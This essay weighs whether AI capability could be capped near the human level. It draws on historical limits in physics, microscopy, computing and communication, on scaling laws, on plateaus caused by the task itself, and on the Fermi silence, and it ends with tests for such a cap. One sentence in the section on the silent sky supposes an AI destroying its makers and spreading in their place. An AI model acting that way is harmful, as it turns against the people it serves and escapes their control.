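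A long run of failures shows only that nobody has succeeded yet. Measurement made the case for the conservation of energy much stronger. In 1845 James Joule used falling weights to turn a paddle in a container of water and recorded how much the water warmed. He found that heating a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit takes as much work as an 890-pound weight does in falling one foot (the modern figure is 778). Other experimenters could check this figure by using it to predict how much heat any machine would produce from a given amount of work. Several scientists also arrived at the law more or less independently between the 1820s and the 1850s.

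Museo Galileo's *The end of perpetual motion?* points out that early thermodynamics assumed, rather than proved, that perpetual motion was impossible. The assumption gained support because it led to correct conclusions about other things. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot used it to derive a limit on the work any engine could get from heat flowing between two temperatures. He wrongly thought heat was a fluid, but Helmholtz reported that Carnot's practical conclusions had agreed with experiment. A limit is more likely to be a law if it still holds after the theory behind it is found to be wrong.

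*What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, discusses a comparison people have made between self-improving AI and a perpetual-motion machine, and whether a similar proof could rule such AI out. Nobody has found one. A self-improving AI would draw electricity, chips and data from outside, so its gains would not come from nothing, and no known law keeps the total amount of intelligence constant. Perpetual motion also has no precedent, whereas the post mentions that evolution produced humans from apes without any intelligence of its own.

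### A limit that microscopists got round

*The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2014) recounts that in 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe concluded that a traditional light microscope could not show detail smaller than 200 nanometres. Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so a single point appears as a blob about half a wavelength wide. Two points closer together than that merge into one blob. Most proteins are only a few nanometres across, so it seemed that biologists would never see how they were arranged in a living cell.

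Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014) explains how Eric Betzig and his colleagues had made images of cells with a resolution of 10 nanometres by 2006. A glowing molecule still looks like a wide blob, but a computer can locate the blob's centre with an error much smaller than its width. With 100 particles of light from one molecule, the error is around 9 nanometres. This fails if many molecules glow close together, because their blobs overlap. Betzig therefore used a protein that starts to glow only after a flash of light. A weak flash switches on a few scattered molecules, the microscope records their centres, and once they have gone dark, another flash switches on a few more.

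Stefan Hell had taken a different approach, using one laser to make the molecules glow and a second, ring-shaped beam to switch off all of them except those in the middle of the ring. He proposed the idea in 1994, had his first grant applications rejected, and obtained images with a resolution of 100 nanometres about five years later.

Neither method breaks Abbe's law, which still determines how tightly a lens can focus light. The supposed limit on microscopes also assumed that neighbouring molecules glow at the same time. An argument for a cap on intelligence can fail in the same way if it combines a correct theorem with a false premise about how a system has to work. The old estimate of the data needed to forecast weather from past records failed for this reason.

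### Loose limits and tight ones

In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, a 2014 review in *Nature*, the computer scientist Igor Markov asks how close real machines come to the limits that theorists have derived. Many of these limits are so loose that they don't affect design. Two estimates based on fundamental physics allowed Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for another 150 or 600 years. The chip industry's forecast at the time was 10 to 20 years.

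Tight limits are rarer. Markov's best example, which the researcher David Fisher published in 1988, concerns how much parallel processors can speed up a long calculation. In t steps, a signal can reach only those processors within a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip their number grows as t², and each of them can perform t operations, so the total work grows as t³. A calculation that needs T operations therefore takes a time of at least about

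T^(1/3) on a flat chip, or T^(1/4) in a three-dimensional one

however many processors the chip has. Leaving out constant factors, a trillion operations would need at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a three-dimensional one. Engineers already feel the effects of this kind of limit. Markov reports that wires account for most of the delay in modern chips, and that a signal cannot cross a whole chip within one clock cycle.

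Chipmakers also got round Abbe's limit. They print circuits by shining laser light through a patterned mask. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and the best lenses, the smallest feature should have been about 69 nanometres. Yet they used the same lasers for the generations of chips known as 45, 22 and 14 nanometres. One technique was to distort the mask so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. Markov concludes that when a limit obstructs progress, understanding its assumptions is the key to getting past it.

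Markov also suggests that persistent engineering trouble can be a sign of an undiscovered limit. His example was the quantum computer. A 2004 roadmap had forecast machines with 50 quantum bits by 2012, and he thought the surprising difficulty of scaling them up might come from unknown limits on communication and entropy. Engineers passed 50 quantum bits by 2019. In 2024, researchers at Google showed that errors in a stored quantum bit roughly halved each time they enlarged the group of physical bits that encoded it. Very large machines may still fail, but so far the trouble looks like an engineering difficulty. Markov's idea was sensible, but ten years of slow progress was too little evidence for it.

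### Five tests for a proposed cap

These cases suggest some tests for a proposed cap. The table applies them to the two historical limits and to the claim that no AI can get far beyond the human level.

| Test | No perpetual motion | No microscope sees below 200 nm (as of 1990) | No AI gets far beyond humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow from accepted theory? | Yes, since the 1840s | Yes, with a hidden premise | No |
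| Does it hold across unrelated designs? | Yes | No | Not in chess or Go |
| Have independent efforts stalled at the same level? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Has any system come close to the bound? | Yes | Yes | Unknown, since nobody has put a number on it |
| Does it stay put when resources grow? | Yes | Yes | No sign of a fixed level so far |

In 1990 the limit on microscope resolution would have passed most of these tests. It fell short only because near-field microscopes, which scan a tiny tip across a surface, could already show finer detail. They worked only on surfaces, so biologists could treat them as a curiosity. One unusual instrument that beats a limit may therefore matter more than many ordinary ones that stay within it.

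The bounds that Landauer and Lloyd derived follow from accepted physics, but the brain is far from reaching them. The closest thing to a theoretical argument for a cap near the human level comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. In posts quoted by the economist Noah Smith in his newsletter, Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, because a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder.

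In Chollet's earlier work, the ratio compares the skill a system gains with the experience it needs. Such a ratio has a maximum, but Chollet doesn't measure how close people are to it. He also accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, though he thinks people can get most of these from external tools. If two learners gained equally from each example but one saw a million times as many examples, they would be equally intelligent by this definition, even though the one that saw more would be far more capable.

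There is also reason to doubt that the human level is a universal limit, because all the evidence for it comes from one design, the human brain. Human brains may be close to the best that neurons can do, but machines are not made of neurons. People have studied Go for thousands of years, yet DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 100 games to 0. Success at one game does not rule out a cap on general intelligence, but it shows that human skill can level off far below what is possible, even after centuries of effort by many people.

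If separate efforts stall at the same point, that is good evidence of a law only if they have little in common. Markov describes how processor speeds stalled. Forecasters had expected chips to reach 10 GHz, but Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it produced too much heat, and other manufacturers stayed between 1 and 6 GHz. These companies all used the same kind of transistor, so their similar speeds are weak evidence of a law of nature. They also kept improving their chips by putting several processors on each one. AI developers likewise train similar networks on similar chips and overlapping collections of text. If they all stalled in the same year, the most likely explanation would be something they share.

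The failure of the best-funded attempt can also mislead. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a Korea Times article by the management writer Gautam Mukunda, describes Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac River in December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew. They had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and they relied on the pilot to make constant corrections, as a cyclist does.

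Claude Shannon's limit on communication shows what a tight bound looks like. For a channel with a bandwidth of B hertz, in which the signal is S/N times as strong as the noise, the greatest number of bits per second that can get through reliably is

B log₂(1 + S/N)

A channel with a bandwidth of one million hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry at most about 10 million bits per second. In 2001 researchers simulated an error-correcting code that needed only about 1% more power than Shannon's minimum, which left little room for a better code to improve on it. More power or bandwidth still raises the limit by an amount that Shannon's formula predicts, so the limit holds only for a given amount of each.

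Even so, Shannon's limit applies to one task, reproducing a message exactly. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) points out that the receiver often needs less. Suppose two offices want to know whether their copies of a huge file match. One can send the other a short fingerprint, calculated from the whole file with a randomly chosen formula. A few hundred bits are enough to make a mistake extremely unlikely, while sending the file might take trillions. So even when a bound is exact and nearly reached, a system can still do far better by changing the task.

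### Why a flattening curve proves little

When researchers plot a model's errors against the computing power used to train it, the curve usually flattens. This may not show where the error will level off, because two very different curves can look almost the same over the range researchers have measured. In this example, C is computing power and the other columns give the error.

| C | 1 + C^(−0.3) | 2 × C^(−0.102) |
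|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 | 0.49 |

The first curve can never fall below 1, while the second keeps falling towards 0. Between C = 1 and C = 100 they differ by at most about 5%, which is easy to miss if the measurements are noisy. At C = 1,000 the difference is about 14%, but measuring it takes ten times as much computing power as the largest experiment so far. Even that result would not settle the matter, because another curve with a floor at 0.5 would pass through the same two points and lie between the others.

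A curve that keeps rising is weak evidence against a cap. In logistic growth, the simplest model of growth towards a ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without one, even though the quantity can double fewer than seven more times.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion about intelligence explosions. Whether a growth process would become infinite in a finite time depends on its whole course, so faster growth later can make up for a slow stretch. Measurements over a limited range can make an explosion more or less likely but cannot confirm it or rule it out. He recommends also tracking whether the returns to research are rising or falling, and how short each round of improvement can become. Similar evidence would help in testing for a cap, because a plateau is easier to interpret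 if researchers know which part of the process has stopped responding.

### The constant in language-model scaling laws

Some scaling laws for language models contain a constant that looks like a ceiling. DeepMind researchers published the best-known one in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and the formula gives the average loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms add up to about 0.25. A larger model with more data would reduce them towards zero, but the predicted loss never falls below 1.69.

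The constant is an estimate of the randomness of the text. After "She ordered a cup of", the next word might be "tea" or "coffee", and no amount of intelligence can determine which one the author chose. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to being unsure among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. The figure depends on the collection of text, how the developers divide it into tokens, and the fit. In 2024 other researchers reanalysed the DeepMind data and put the constant at 1.82.

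A model that reached this floor would be extremely capable, because it would have to predict correctly wherever the preceding text determined what came next, even where the author had needed years to work it out. If a paper stated a difficult equation and then gave its solution, the model would have to predict the solution from the text before it.

The average loss also hides this kind of ability. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on difficult reasoning, and that a better model raises the probability it gives to the right token from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002. The improvement would be almost invisible on a graph, although the model now solves problems it used to fail. Developers can also train a model further with rewards for correct answers, and the constant does not apply to that stage.

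### When the task runs out first

A system can stop improving at a task because no better performance is possible. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, a solved game, which researchers proved in 2007 is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Two programs could both play checkers perfectly even if one could do nothing else and the other could also design aircraft, so a plateau in checkers is not evidence of a cap on the player's intelligence.

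Scores can also level off because the test cannot measure further improvement. If 5 of the 100 answers in a marking key are wrong, a perfect student scores 95. Ord notes that the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons go up to only 16 hours of human work, so they cannot distinguish a system that can manage a month's work from one that can manage a year's. Human judges set a similar limit. If they cannot tell a very good legal argument from a brilliant one, scores will level off near what they can recognise, even if the arguments keep improving.

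In other cases a better result is possible, but intelligence alone cannot achieve it. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, call this intelligence saturation. In their example, a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely intelligent would still miss some balls that are out of reach or too fast for human muscles. They argue that much of the economy is similar, because it needs physical work as well as thought. By their figures, large manufacturing construction projects take more than two years on average, however good the plans are.

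A simple formula shows the effect. Let I be the amount of intelligence and P the amount of physical capacity, and suppose that output is

2 / (1/I + 1/P)

If intelligence (I) and physical work (P) both start at 1, output is 1. Raising I to 10 increases output to 1.82, and raising it to 1,000 increases output only to just under 2, which is the limit when P is 1. Doubling P would double that limit. If intelligence could fully replace physical work, output might instead be the average of I and P, which has no limit as I grows. Körding and Marinescu say that the outcome depends on how easily one can replace the other, and that economists could measure this. A reader commenting on their article objects that intelligence could also design robots and the factories to make them, so P would not stay fixed for long.

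The difference between these kinds of plateau matters for the debate that Noah Smith describes on his blog, Noahpinion. Smith thinks machines more intelligent than people have already arrived, yet the economy has barely changed. He considers the possibility that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, and that humans are already near the maximum at drawing conclusions from sparse data. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he discusses mathematics, but like a fairly smart normal person when he recommends a place for lunch.

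The lunch example is more likely to involve a limit on the task. How much someone enjoys a meal depends on their mood and on what the cook does that day, and most choices in a good neighbourhood are about equally good, so even a perfect adviser could do little better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think that many important tasks are limited in this way, with a high irreducible error that trained people are already close to. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events like elections.

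Smith credits the writer Ruxandra Teslo with a simpler explanation for the unchanged economy, which is that regulations and other frictions slow the use of AI. Mukunda adds that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear, as in programming. The Los Alamos laboratory, which brought together many of the world's best physicists to design the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. The economy would change slowly under any of these explanations, so growth figures cannot be used to tell whether the systems themselves are close to a cap.

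### The record up to late 2026

Direct measurements of AI systems are more informative. The research group Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that harder tests can still measure progress when models reach the top of the easier ones. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's September 2026 analysis put the rate of increase since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The index shows no sign of levelling off.

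But the inputs have also grown. If effective compute rises about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a steady gain of 14 points a year means that each gain takes about ten times as much effective compute as the last. If spending on chips slowed, the index would probably rise more slowly too, and people might mistake a shortage of money for a cap. A fair test would compare the index with effective compute rather than time. The scale also has no natural maximum, so a straight line on it does not show how much room for improvement is left.

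Mathematics is harder to reconcile with a cap at the human level. According to Noahpinion, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI says its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. AI models also found the algorithms that have probably refuted the exponential time hypothesis.

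These successes may come from the quantity of thinking. Thousands of copies working quickly for 88 hours may do as much thinking as a person could in centuries, and none of their individual ideas need be beyond a good mathematician. Systems can also check mathematics quickly and reliably, so they can discard their mistakes. The results therefore don't settle whether machines can have better ideas than any person could. They show that a group of machines can find answers that the world's mathematicians had missed, and a cap on the quality of each idea would not prevent that.

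Mukunda also cites evidence of diminishing returns. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This shows that ideas in one field are getting harder to find for people whose intelligence has stayed about the same. More intelligent researchers might need far fewer colleagues, or might face the same slow experiments, and we can't tell which from this figure.

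### The silent sky

Some people look for evidence beyond the Earth. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun. If life is common and intelligence has no low cap, some civilisation might have built a superintelligence long ago, and it might have spread widely enough for astronomers to notice. Sandberg's swarm of computers around a star, for example, would give off a vast amount of infrared heat. Astronomers have searched for such heat without a confirmed discovery. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) suggests that physical limits on computation might keep living systems from reaching certain levels of intelligence, and argues that these limits should guide the search for life.

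A cap near the human level would not explain the silence well, because spreading through the galaxy may not require much more than human intelligence. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, travels at about 17 kilometres per second. At that speed it would take about 1.8 billion years to cross the galaxy, which is more than 10 billion years old. At 1% of the speed of light, the journey would take 10 million years. A civilisation no more intelligent than ours would still have to build probes that could repair and copy themselves, but it would have had plenty of time to learn how.

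There are many other explanations. Life, or complex life, may be so rare that we are alone in the observable universe. The light from distant civilisations may not have reached us yet. Advanced systems may also be hard to see. Sandberg's cold planet-sized computer, Zeus, would radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, far too little for today's telescopes to detect at the distance of another star. Disaster caused by AI is a weaker explanation, because an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist and could spread in their place.

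A calculation with made-up numbers shows that the silence is only weak evidence for a low cap. Suppose the prior probability of a low cap is 10%, and there is a 50% chance that no other civilisation has arisen within view, in which case the sky is silent with or without a cap. If others have arisen, suppose the chance of silence is 50% with a low cap and 10% without one. The overall probability of silence is then 75% with a low cap and 55% without one, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of a low cap from 10% to only about 13%. The increase would be even smaller if there were a higher chance that no other civilisation has arisen.

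### What would count for or against a cap near human level

A plateau would be persuasive evidence of a cap if it appeared where better results were known to exist. In route planning, for example, mathematicians can prove that no route is shorter than a certain length and so measure how much room remains. Researchers would need a broad set of such tasks, with answers that people or computers could check even if they could not find them. If systems with 1,000 times as much effective compute got no further on these tasks, and this happened to teams using different algorithms, hardware and data, belief in a cap should rise considerably. It should rise much more if someone had derived the level of the plateau in advance from an accepted theory.

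A plateau in one family of models would be much weaker evidence of a law, especially if companies were running short of money, chips or training text at the time. A plateau on a test that people had written and marked would also be much weaker evidence.

Evidence against a cap would come from contests in which people and machines had the same information. Suppose an AI system and a team of experts developed drugs using the same medical data, the same budget for experiments and the same deadline. If the AI's drugs worked much more often, over many trials, the experts could not have been close to the limit set by the data. A similar contest, in which both sides learn an unfamiliar game, would test Chollet's conjecture. If a system that had not trained on similar games needed a tenth as many attempts as the best human players, that would show that people had been far from the best possible conversion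 ratio.

Elections could test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If AI forecasts beat the best human teams by a wide margin for several election cycles, the irreducible error must be lower than they think. A tie would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the AI had reached its own limit or that nobody could have predicted the results any better.
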